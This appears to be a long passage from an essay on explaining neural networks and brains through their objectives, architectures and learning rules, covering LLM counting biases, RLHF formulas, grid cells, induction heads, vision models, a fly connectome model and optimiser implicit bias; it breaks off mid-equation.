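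Models with the same pretraining objective can also fail in different ways. In Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, seven open-weight models counted lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5 32B was always right for lists of ten common words but right only 5% of the time for lists of eleven, often giving a nearby even number instead. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, it almost always guessed too low. OLMo 2 32B tended to give a few middling numbers, and the frequency of whole numbers in a sample of 50,000 documents from its public training data did not explain which ones.

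The researchers also fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity. It recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the models answered wrongly, so the information was usually present in the network but didn't reach the output. This is compatible with a bias towards certain answers, but next-token prediction can't explain why Qwen's bias differs from Llama's.

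Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure such biases directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave models random strings of letters and asked which shift cipher had produced them. Because the strings were random, no shift was a better answer than any other. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models still chose some shifts more often than others, and the favored shifts differed between models.

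Other work supports the general mechanism. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formally describes how a model can choose an answer that is frequent in its training data over the one the prompt supports. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a controlled test with 50 pairs of invented people. The researchers further trained copies of the same model, varying only how often each person appeared with a particular institution. This shifted which person in the pair the model later chose, even though the prompt linked both to that institution.

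The effect is uneven, however. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests judgements of grammar, the average accuracy of seven models on one type of passive sentence fell from 80% with common words to 66% with the rarest, but hardly changed on causative sentences. Model size also matters. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted artificial tasks into pretraining data at chosen frequencies and found that larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. This may partly explain why some of the failures found in GPT-4 have faded.

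### "It only predicts the next token"

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reject some critics' argument that language models cannot reason or understand anything because their training objective is so simple that they must be repeating memorised patterns. They think this argument rests on misconceptions about optimisation and cognitive capacity. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call a broader version of the mistake the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a system lacks a capacity merely because its operations can be described in humbler terms. For example, it would be wrong to conclude that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers that strike strings.

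The next-token loss scores a model's outputs, so it sets no limit on the computation behind them. The training text includes lines such as "17 + 34 =", and there are far too many possible sums to memorise, so a network that learns to add will have a lower loss than one that doesn't. Natural selection has a similarly simple criterion, leaving descendants, and it produced brains that can do algebra. Showing that language models lack some capacity would require evidence that their architecture can't support it or that they fail suitable tests.

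Research on whether models can keep track of other people's beliefs has produced findings that could not have come from inspecting the loss. In a standard test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and the model has to say what the person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 could pass this test, but it often failed to adjust its answer when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. Later researchers found that many such failures disappeared when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. Keller and Eisenmann report that some researchers conclude that theory of mind may take a different form in language models than in people.

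We also can't infer from the objective that a model has every ability that perfect prediction would require. A perfect predictor of novels would have to keep track of what each character believes, but actual models are imperfect and may have learned cruder methods that work most of the time.

McCoy and colleagues are careful to claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that any task is impossible. The first version of their paper is worded less carefully in places. It recommends viewing a model that solves maths problems as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems", which readers could easily take as a claim about what the model can't do.

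### Objectives after pretraining

The phrase "next-token predictor" also describes commercial models incompletely. They still produce text one token at a time, but post-training adds several objectives.

Instruction tuning keeps the formula of the next-token loss and changes the text, so that the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. When people choose between pairs of answers, a common loss for the reward model is

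$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_2$ is the other answer and $r$ is the score from the reward model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

Developers then train the language model to get high scores without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage and $\pi$ is the model in training, a typical objective is to maximise

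$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective also has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The earlier model's probabilities remain as a factor, so pretraining still has an influence even if this second stage works perfectly. In the example above, the odds of the right answer relative to its rival were 9 to 100. The reward model would have to score the right answer higher by $\beta \log(100/9)$, or about $2.4\beta$, to make the two equally likely. This is one possible reason that some biases survive post-training.

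For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program that checks the answer and gives a reward, such as 1 or 0. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy gives all its probability to correct answers, however unusual their wording. In practice the starting model's probabilities still matter, because a model that never produces a correct answer to a problem gets no reward to learn from.

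These stages complicate the claim that the objective is short and readable. The formula for human feedback is short, but the score $r$ comes from another large network, the reward model, which has no short description. If raters tended to prefer long answers, the reward model may have learned to give longer answers higher scores, and the formula would not show this. To explain the final model by its objective, one first has to explain the reward model, from the raters' choices or from its internal circuits. Even then, the language model may acquire goals that differ from the objective.

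An explanation also has to identify the training stage at which a behaviour appeared. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen models already did better on lists of even length than on lists of odd length after pretraining, and that instruction tuning widened the gap. After pretraining, OLMo's wrong answers tended to be small numbers, and preference training shifted them towards mid-range numbers. McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their original analysis because pretraining is much longer. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis must cover every kind of optimisation a system has been through.

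### Inferring a brain's objective

Neuroscientists have no loss function to read, so Richards and colleagues, among others, have considered possible objectives for the brain, including obtaining reward and predicting sensory input. Another candidate is efficient coding, which means conveying as much information as possible with limited neural resources. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) recall in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* that theorists have used efficient coding to explain how a fly's eye responds to light, why cells in the retina compare the centre of a small patch with its surroundings, and why cells in the visual cortex respond to features that occur sparsely in natural images.

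A researcher can test such an idea by optimising a model for the proposed objective and comparing the result with the brain. A match suggests that the brain may have a similar objective, but this inference can be difficult, as it is for grid cells.

A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of the points of a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Cells in one module have the same lattice, shifted but not rotated from cell to cell, while other modules have different lattices. Related cells fire at lattice points only when the animal faces a certain way.

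There is good evidence that grid cells help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. In one study, mice without certain glutamate receptors in the surrounding brain regions had disrupted grid cells, although their other spatial cells were intact, and they were worse at path integration. It is harder to explain why the brain uses hexagonal lattices for this.

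In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained on navigation had developed units resembling grid cells. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to track position and found some lattices, though these were often square. Andrea Banino and colleagues found grid-like units in one layer of a large navigation system. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later questioned whether Banino's units were any more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Their own networks received a simulated animal's velocity and had to predict the activity of place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location. These networks developed clear hexagonal lattices, and the objective of tracking position began to seem enough to explain grid cells.

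Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this conclusion in 2022. They trained thousands of networks with different settings and found that hexagons depended on choices outside the task of tracking position. The most important choice was the shape of the place-cell activity that the network had to predict. In Sorscher's networks, each target was a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression, made by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one. Recordings from real place cells fit a plain bell curve better. This kind of network developed no grid cells when trained with plain bell curves or many other realistic targets.

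Any pattern of activity across a room is a sum of waves with different spacings. When the targets are plain bell curves, the widest waves are the strongest, and strength falls off smoothly as the spacing shrinks. The subtracted curves instead make waves of one intermediate spacing the strongest, so the network does best by representing those. If firing rates cannot be negative, the best combination is three sets of waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. Much of the pattern therefore came from the targets the researchers chose.

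Sorscher and colleagues replied that grid cells had appeared in exactly the conditions where their published theory predicted them, and Schaeffer and colleagues answered with two further papers. In their January 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington think the need for particular settings is not fatal, because the brain could have those settings. They consider the unrealistic targets a much more serious problem.

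They still conclude that path integration is part of the explanation. Models that only encode position can produce hexagons, but their lattices point in two directions 30 degrees apart, which doesn't match recordings. When a model also has to path-integrate, the lattices line up. The review's own simulations, with few neurons and no negative firing rates, show how the result depends on the objective:

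| How the objective scores the code | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: rewards separating all positions further | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear: rewards separating only positions that are still easy to confuse | Cells with many irregular firing places | Several grid modules |

With many neurons, all four versions produce place cells. So tracking position leads to several grid modules only when resources are limited and the measure of accuracy is suitable.

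*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates what the task determines from what it leaves open. If an animal walks one lattice spacing along either of two lattice directions, the activity of the whole module returns to where it started. The possible patterns of activity therefore form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Xu and colleagues derive this shape from path integration, together with assumptions such as limited firing rates, but the shape does not determine the firing pattern of a single cell. In networks they built to have a torus, hexagons appeared only when the torus was intermediate in size, while the patterns were blurred when it was small and squarish when it was large.

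Some of the networks with units that resemble grid cells seem to work differently from the brain. In two studies, standard recurrent networks could track position by path integration without their hexagonal units, and relied mostly on other units that fired in parallel bands. In the brain, the connections between grid cells and direction-sensitive cells match a different mechanism, which pushes a bump of activity across the module as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington call this discrepancy unresolved and know of no trained network that reproduces all the main features of grid cells.

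A resemblance between a network and a brain is good evidence for an objective only if that objective usually produces the resemblance and others usually don't. Hexagonal lattices were weak evidence by both standards, because networks trained to track position often lacked them and models without path integration could have them. The shared orientation of the cells in a module is better evidence, because models that only encode position have not reproduced it. But researchers already had reason to suspect path integration from the experiments on mice, and theorists could test their models against several precise features of the cells. Few other brain areas offer as much evidence, and the argument about grid cells still took about a decade.

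## What the architecture explains

Two networks with the same objective can compute the same predictions in different ways, and the architecture limits which ways are possible. In a GPT model, for example, an attention head can use information from the current token and earlier ones, but not from later ones. Training cannot change this, so the model's activations at the third word of a sentence never depend on the fourth.

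### How an induction head works

Text often repeats itself. If an article has mentioned Ada Lovelace, "Lovelace" will probably follow the next "Ada", and a model that can use earlier text to predict such repetitions will have a lower loss. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism small transformers use to do this, which they called an induction head. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the rule: if the current token is A, and B followed the previous occurrence of A, predict B.

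The text "blue jay saw blue" should therefore continue with "jay". In the standard form of the mechanism, two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. The first looks back one place from every token and copies what it finds into that token's list of numbers, so that the list for "jay" now also records that "blue" came before it. The second, which is the induction head itself, forms a query from the current token, "blue", and compares it with what each list records about the preceding token:

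| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | blue | jay | saw | blue |
| Preceding token, copied in by the first head | none | blue | jay | saw |
| Does it match the query "blue"? | no | yes | no | no |

The match is at the second position. The induction head copies "jay" from there into the current token's list, which makes "jay" more likely as the next token.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for this, without any feed-forward blocks. The first head only has to use the distance between two tokens, and the second only has to compare their contents.

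The mechanism does not work with a single layer. The query "blue" could still match the other "blue" in the first position, but copying from there would yield only "blue". The head needs to attend to "jay". Tokens exchange information only through attention, so at the start of the first layer the list for "jay" contains no information about its neighbour.

### The lower bound for one layer

A very large single layer could get round the problem. It could copy the entire text into the list of the final token and leave the search to whatever processing comes afterwards. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that there is no much cheaper way. Suppose that the layer has $h$ heads, that each works with lists of $m$ numbers, and that each number has $p$ bits. To solve the task for every text of $n$ tokens, the layer must satisfy

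$$h \, m \, p \;\ge\; c \, n$$

for some constant $c$. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads and a fixed $m$, while $p$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Doubling the length of the text thus doubles the size that a single layer needs, but costs two layers only a few more bits per number.

The proof uses the transformer to send messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number $i$ and wants to know Alice's $i$-th bit, but only Alice may send anything. Since she doesn't know $i$, she has to send at least $k$ bits. They write a text together, in which Alice's bits go in every second place and Bob puts a "?" before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The text ends with another "?". If Alice has 101 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The induction rule predicts the token that followed the earlier "?", which is 0, the bit Bob wanted.

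An attention head computes a weighted average over all the tokens. At the final "?" its output is

$$Y = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

where $A$ is the weighted sum of the values from Alice's tokens, $Z_A$ is the sum of their weights, and $B$ and $Z_B$ are the same for the tokens that Bob knows. Alice can work out her half without seeing his. She needs to send only $A/Z_A$ and $\log Z_A$ for each head, which takes a number of bits proportional to $hmp$, and Bob can then finish the computation and read off the answer. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, Alice would have sent the string in too few bits, which is impossible. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer mixes Alice's tokens with Bob's, and the sums in the second layer no longer separate.

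The theorem holds however the network processes each token before and after the attention step, so adding feed-forward blocks to the single layer would not help. But it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. One layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads that work with 64 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the product is 12,288 bits, more than the roughly 512 bits Alice would have to send for the model's maximum input of 1,024 tokens. The bound therefore doesn't exclude a single layer of that size.

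Evidence from training suggests that such a layer would fail in practice. Sanford and colleagues report that Alberto Bietti and colleagues (2023) had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task, at least with one way of generating the data, whereas two-layer transformers could learn it. An architecture can thus make a computation impossible below a certain size and possible but hard to learn above it.

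Harder versions of the task show how depth extends what a network can do. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a. The final token is "a", and the previous "a", in sixth place, is followed by "b", so the ordinary answer is "b". The two-hop version then looks for the previous "b", which is in fourth place, and answers with the token after it, "c". According to Sanford and colleagues, the number of layers needed for $k$ hops grows with the logarithm of $k$, if a conjecture about parallel computation holds. Matching a longer stretch of text is easier than adding hops. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match the last $k$ tokens instead of just the last one, for any $k$.

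The architecture explains why the standard induction head can't be in the first layer, and why an earlier layer has to attend to the preceding token. It also explains why this task is easier for a transformer than for a recurrent network with fixed-size memory. If a text lists $k$ names, each followed by a 0 or a 1, and then repeats one of them, the recurrent network must have stored all $k$ bits before it reaches the repeated name, while a transformer can look back at the list. But a two-layer transformer can also ignore repetition, and whether it learns to use repetition depends on the objective and on data that favour learning from context, as well as on the architecture.

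### Vision networks with different designs

Convolutional networks have a strong inductive bias for images. They slide small grids of weights across the picture, so a detector that learns to find an edge in one corner will find it anywhere. A three-by-three grid has nine weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 2.5 billion. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats them much like tokens of text. It has to learn from examples many regularities that convolution builds in.

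Evidence is mixed on the expectation that convolution helps most when examples are scarce, and matters less or even hurts performance when there are plenty. Early results fitted this expectation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) found that, after training on a large collection of images, vision transformers needed a half to a quarter of the computation that ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, needed to reach the same performance. But *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported that a redesigned convolutional network matched or beat a leading transformer of similar size, even after training on a large dataset.

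Much of the transformers' advantage may have come from weak opponents. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pointed out that researchers had usually compared transformers with the original ResNets, and that the strongest transformers had received far more computation than any convolutional network. They trained a newer convolutional design, NFNet, on about four billion labelled images and then adapted it to ImageNet. These are their results beside published ones for transformers:

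| Network | Type | Pretraining (thousand chip-core hours, estimated) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The match in data and computation is approximate. The transformers learned from a three-billion-image version of the dataset, and NFNet was designed with this chip in mind. Still, the four accuracies lie within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, while the best NFNet trained without the extra images reached only 86.8%. Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one that can express the required functions and has stable gradient flow.

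That qualification matters because both families in the table were selected over years of competition between designs, and most possible architectures would do much worse. Comparing good designs shows that several of them are good enough for this task, but it can't show that the architecture doesn't matter.

### The same picture from the same noise

Accuracy is a coarse measure, since two networks can both be right 90% of the time and make different mistakes. Image generators allow a more detailed comparison. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. If no further randomness is added, the starting noise determines the final picture.

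In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave seven diffusion models the same 10,000 samples of noise. All were trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, but they differed in training procedure and architecture, and one was a transformer. A separate network designed to detect copied images scored the similarity of the resulting pictures. Even the two least similar models produced matching pictures from 70% of the samples. Two other kinds of image generator, GANs and variational autoencoders, showed no such agreement.

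The objective partly explains why the models agree. One function removes noise best on average, and Zhang and colleagues derived its formula for a finite training set. A model that followed this formula exactly would only reproduce training pictures, and models that are large compared with their training set come close to doing so. With more data, the models produce new pictures but still agree, so they must depart from the exact minimum of their training loss in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues think the models all approach the true distribution the photographs came from. To support this, they trained one model on pictures generated by another, and the two matched on 80% of noise samples.

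Architecture made a difference when the researchers used the models for another task, filling in missing parts of an image. The convolutional U-Nets still agreed with one another, as did the transformers, but agreement between the two groups fell considerably. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the procedure gives the models inputs unlike any used in training, but they left this for later study. If they are right, shared training constrains different architectures much more tightly on inputs like those used in training than on other inputs.

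### Predicting activity in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have made similar comparisons using the brain as the standard. They show the same images to a person or monkey and to a network, fit a weighted sum of the network's units to the recorded brain activity, and test how well it predicts the response to new images. If a certain architecture were responsible for how the visual cortex works, networks with that architecture should predict the cortex's activity better.

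Conwell and colleagues (2024) tested many vision models against human visual cortex in this way, comparing architectures, objectives and training images. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that vastly different architectures could do about equally well, and that the variety of a model's training images was the most consistent influence.

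Höfling and colleagues found much the same with video. They compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people who watched over a thousand three-second clips. The best models included a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, a convolutional network and a transformer both trained to match pictures with captions, and a transformer that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. In most visual areas, several models were statistically as good as the best one.

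Conwell and colleagues used networks that others had already trained, which tend to differ in many respects at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained over 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, size and number of training images, from one per category up to the full dataset, and compared the networks with neural recordings from monkeys. Architecture made a large difference when there were few training images. Convolutional ResNets and EfficientNets resembled the brain fairly well even before any training, and CORnet-S, which adds recurrent connections inspired by the brain, did well after very little training. Vision transformers started with much lower scores. The scores converged as the number of images increased, and the fitted curve for neural recordings levelled off at 0.48 out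 of a possible 1.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended this to people with a larger comparison on eight datasets, including human brain scans and EEG. It found the same early gaps and later convergence, with some transformers eventually overtaking CORnet-S. Architecture mattered again when some networks were trained further on the brain recordings. A small vision transformer improved on most datasets, though only slightly, while two convolutional networks gained little or got worse.

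The convergence may partly reflect an insensitive measure. Gokce and colleagues found that the score depended most on how much brain data they had for fitting the weighted sum, which is not a property of the network. In Höfling and colleagues' study, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did, but few would conclude that these models resemble a human brain more than another human brain does. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reduced each network to fewer than ten dimensions that it shared with other networks, and its similarity to the brain barely changed. The usual scores may therefore reflect little of what is distinctive about a design.

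Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test. Each brain region resembles some regions more than others, and this profile varies little from person to person. A model of a region should have the same profile. Many of the top-ranked models did not, and models with equal scores on the usual measure differed sharply on this one. The safest conclusion is that many architectures learn features that can predict activity in the visual cortex, but this doesn't show that they compute those features as the cortex does.

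### A network built from the fly's wiring

In the fruit fly, researchers can use the real wiring instead of choosing an architecture. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections taken from electron microscope images. The images show which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not how strong a single synapse is or how quickly a neuron responds. The researchers assumed that these properties are the same for all neurons of a type, or for all connections between two types, which left only 734 unknown numbers.

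The researchers found these numbers by gradient descent, training the network to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in film clips. A small second network converted the first network's activity into the estimate, but it received activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The researchers used no recordings of neural activity in training. They trained 50 such models, picked the ten that did best at the task, and compared their neurons with what 26 earlier studies had measured in living flies.

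Fly neurons tend to respond either to light getting brighter or to light getting dimmer, and physiologists knew the preference of 32 cell types. The typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also identified the fly's motion detectors. These are the T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and the T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges. The models made some errors, such as predicting the wrong response for one of the cell types that provide input to T5.

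Lappalainen and colleagues tested what the wiring contributed by removing either the task training or the detailed wiring. Models with the full wiring but random values for the 734 parameters still predicted most of the cells' preferences for brighter or dimmer light, but predicted motion responses poorly. Models trained on the task but given only the connections between cell types, not between individual neurons, failed at both. The wiring alone therefore explained most of the light preferences, but the motion responses required both the wiring and the task.

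Even this combination did not determine every cell type's preferred direction of motion. One subtype of T4 cell preferred upward motion in some of the 50 models, as it does in the fly, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. The models with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the task, at 5.297, but the averages for the other two groups were close, at 5.316 and 5.357.

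The sparseness of the fly's wiring helped, because a wiring diagram constrains a network more when it rules out most connections. The researchers showed this in a simulation with networks that classified handwritten digits, using only the knowledge of which neurons were connected and estimating the rest by training. The median correlation between the estimated and true activity was 0.85 when each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when each had 80%.

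### Built-in wiring and learned circuits

A standard transformer is close to the second extreme. Within each block, every number in a token's list can influence every other, and the code rules out few connections apart from those to later tokens. Marblestone and colleagues observed that machine learning often starts from simple and relatively uniform architectures. The 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 all run the same code and start with random weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count these starting weights as part of the learning rule rather than the architecture.

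The architecture can't explain which head in a layer becomes an induction head. Before training, the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 have the same form and their weights are drawn from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to become one. Layers are different because their order matters, so we can predict that the standard induction head won't be in the first layer. Unlike the heads in a layer, T4 cells in the fly can be identified by type in every animal, and they have the same kinds of neighbours.

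Richards and colleagues count the brain's circuit anatomy as its architecture and regard it as partly innate. This use of the word is reasonable, but it covers much more than "architecture" does for a transformer. The fly model took a million and a half connections and their relative strengths from measurements, and learned 734 numbers in training. The smallest GPT-2 learned all 124 million of its weights. Suppose someone measured all of those weights except for a few hundred scale factors. A researcher could use the measurements to find the induction heads, but the explanation for where they are would lie in the learned weights rather than the architecture.

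An explanation from wiring can also closely resemble a circuit explanation. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the connections of six cell types in the same part of the fly's brain to predict that they encode the orientation of what the fly sees. An interpretability researcher would reason about a trained network in the same way, inferring function from connections. Lappalainen and colleagues similarly traced the direction preference of T4 cells in their models to fast excitation and delayed inhibition from particular neighbours. Such findings count as explanations by architecture in a fly, but equivalent findings in a transformer would describe what training produced.

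The mammalian cortex probably lies in between, since the genomic bottleneck leaves many individual connections to development and experience. Neuroscientists are now discussing a complete wiring diagram of a mouse's brain. It would include both inherited and learned connections, and researchers would have to tell them apart by comparing animals of different ages or with different experiences.

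## What the learning rule explains

Many settings of a language model's weights would fit its training text about equally well. Explaining the trained network therefore includes explaining why the learning rule arrived at one setting rather than another.

### Which weight changes improve the objective

Richards and colleagues accept learning rules that never compute a gradient, and a short approximation shows why they can. If a rule changes each weight $w_i$ by a small amount $\Delta w_i$, the loss changes by roughly

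$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i \Delta w_i \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

This sum is the inner product of the weight change and the gradient. The loss falls whenever the sum is negative, which means that the weights move in a direction less than 90 degrees from steepest descent. Gradient descent sets $\Delta w_i = -\eta \, \partial L / \partial w_i$, so every term is negative or zero, but other changes also reduce the loss. Suppose that two weights have slopes of 3 and 1. Lowering both by 0.01, regardless of their slopes, reduces the loss by about 0.04. Lowering the first by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.02 still reduces it by about 0.01, even though the second weight moves the wrong way.

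The simplest rule of this kind, which Marblestone and colleagues call "twiddle", nudges one weight and checks whether the loss falls. If it does, the rule moves the weight that way. If not, it moves the weight the other way or leaves it alone. This needs a separate test for every weight. Nudging all the weights at once in a random direction needs only one test, and half of all random directions lead downhill. But with $n$ weights, a step in a random direction typically reduces the loss by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as an equally long step in the steepest downhill direction. For the smallest GPT-2, that fraction is about 1/11,000.

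Some learning rules improve an objective without measuring it. Hebbian plasticity strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Marblestone and colleagues point out that certain versions of it find the directions in which a neuron's inputs vary most, and so minimise the error in reconstructing those inputs from a few numbers. But a purely Hebbian synapse receives no information about whether the animal's last movement succeeded, so Hebbian plasticity alone can't fully explain learned skills.

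### Backpropagation

Credit assignment, or working out how each weight should change, is hardest for weights far from the output. Backpropagation does it with the chain rule of calculus. In a network with one unit per layer, let

$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$$

where $t$ is the target. If $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$ and $t = 5$, then $h = 2$, the output is 6, and the error $e = y - t$ is 1. The slopes are

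$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = e\,h = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = e\,w_2\,x = 3$$

The first weight affects the output only through the second, so its slope contains the error multiplied by $w_2$. In a deep network, the program carries the errors back one layer at a time in this way and obtains every slope in a single backward pass. That pass takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Twiddling the weights one at a time would take 124 million forward runs to obtain the same slopes for the smallest GPT-2.

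In the learning rule, backpropagation computes the gradient and the optimiser uses it to change the weights. Different optimisers can produce different networks from the same objective, architecture and data.

### Two optimisers and one equation

The smallest case has two weights, $a$ and $b$. The model outputs $a$ times its first input plus $b$ times its second. It has one training example, the input (2, 1) with the target 5, so every solution of $2a + b = 5$ has zero loss. Both weights start at zero.

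With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is $(2r, r)$, where $r = 2a + b - 5$. Gradient descent always changes $a$ twice as much as $b$, so it can only stop at (2, 1). If the optimiser instead uses only the sign of each slope, $a$ and $b$ change by equal amounts, because the two slopes have the same sign. They then arrive at (5/3, 5/3), as long as the steps shrink towards the end.

| | Gradient descent | Sign of the gradient only |
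|---|---|---|
| Final weights | (2, 1) | (5/3, 5/3) |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 5 | 5.56 |
| Largest weight | 2 | 1.67 |
| Prediction for the input (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Out of infinitely many solutions, gradient descent found the one with the smallest sum of squares, while the sign method found the one whose largest weight is as small as possible. The loss includes neither criterion, and the training example gives no reason to predict 1 rather than 0 for the new input. The result also depends on the starting point, and gradient descent from $a = 1$, $b = 0$ ends at (2.2, 0.6) and predicts 1.6.

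### What AdamW favours

The sign method is a close relative of AdamW, long the usual optimiser for language models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Adam, the version of AdamW without its separate weight decay, also reached the solution with the smallest maximum weight in a toy regression problem. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the slope $g$ and another, $v$, of its square:

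$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda w\right)$$

(In practice, programs also correct both averages for having started at zero, and add a tiny number to $\sqrt{v}$.) If the slope stays constant, $m/\sqrt{v}$ approaches 1 or −1, and the weight moves at the same speed whether the slope is steep or shallow. If the slope keeps changing sign, $m$ stays small and the weight hardly moves. The term $\lambda w$, called weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero.

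It would be natural to assume that weight decay amounts to adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved something different. Suppose that each step uses the whole dataset, and that the settings meet some mild conditions. If AdamW then settles at a point, that point satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum of the written loss under the constraint

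$$|w_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \quad \text{for every weight}$$

Under the sign method, a weight rests only where the push from the slope cancels the decay. If the slope isn't zero, the push has size 1, so the weight can only rest where $\lambda |w| = 1$. A weight that rests inside this limit must therefore have a slope of zero, as it would without decay.

This is an unusually exact statement of a hidden preference, but it probably has little effect on an ordinary pretraining run. *nanoGPT* sets $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the limit is 10, while most of its weights start with a typical size of 0.02. Real runs also use small batches and stop long before the weights settle. The solution AdamW reaches in practice probably depends more on the path it takes than on this limit.

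### Large steps and curvature

The step size also limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. In the two-weight example, each step multiplies the remaining error $r$ by $1 - 5\eta$, where 5 is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. A step size of 0.1 halves the error, while a step size of 0.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum by more at every step. In general, gradient descent is stable on a bowl-shaped loss only if the curvature $S$ in the steepest direction is below $2/\eta$.

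That example has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the weights move. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01, which gives a threshold of 200. The curvature reached the threshold after about 2,900 steps. The weights then swung from side to side, more widely each time, and the loss rose. Then the curvature dropped, the swings died down, and the loss kept falling over the long run, although by the usual theory training should have diverged. The cycle repeated, and the curvature stayed close to 200.

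The swings themselves bring the curvature down. Let $\bar{w}$ be the middle of the swing, $u$ the direction of greatest curvature and $x$ the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar{w} + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar{w}) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

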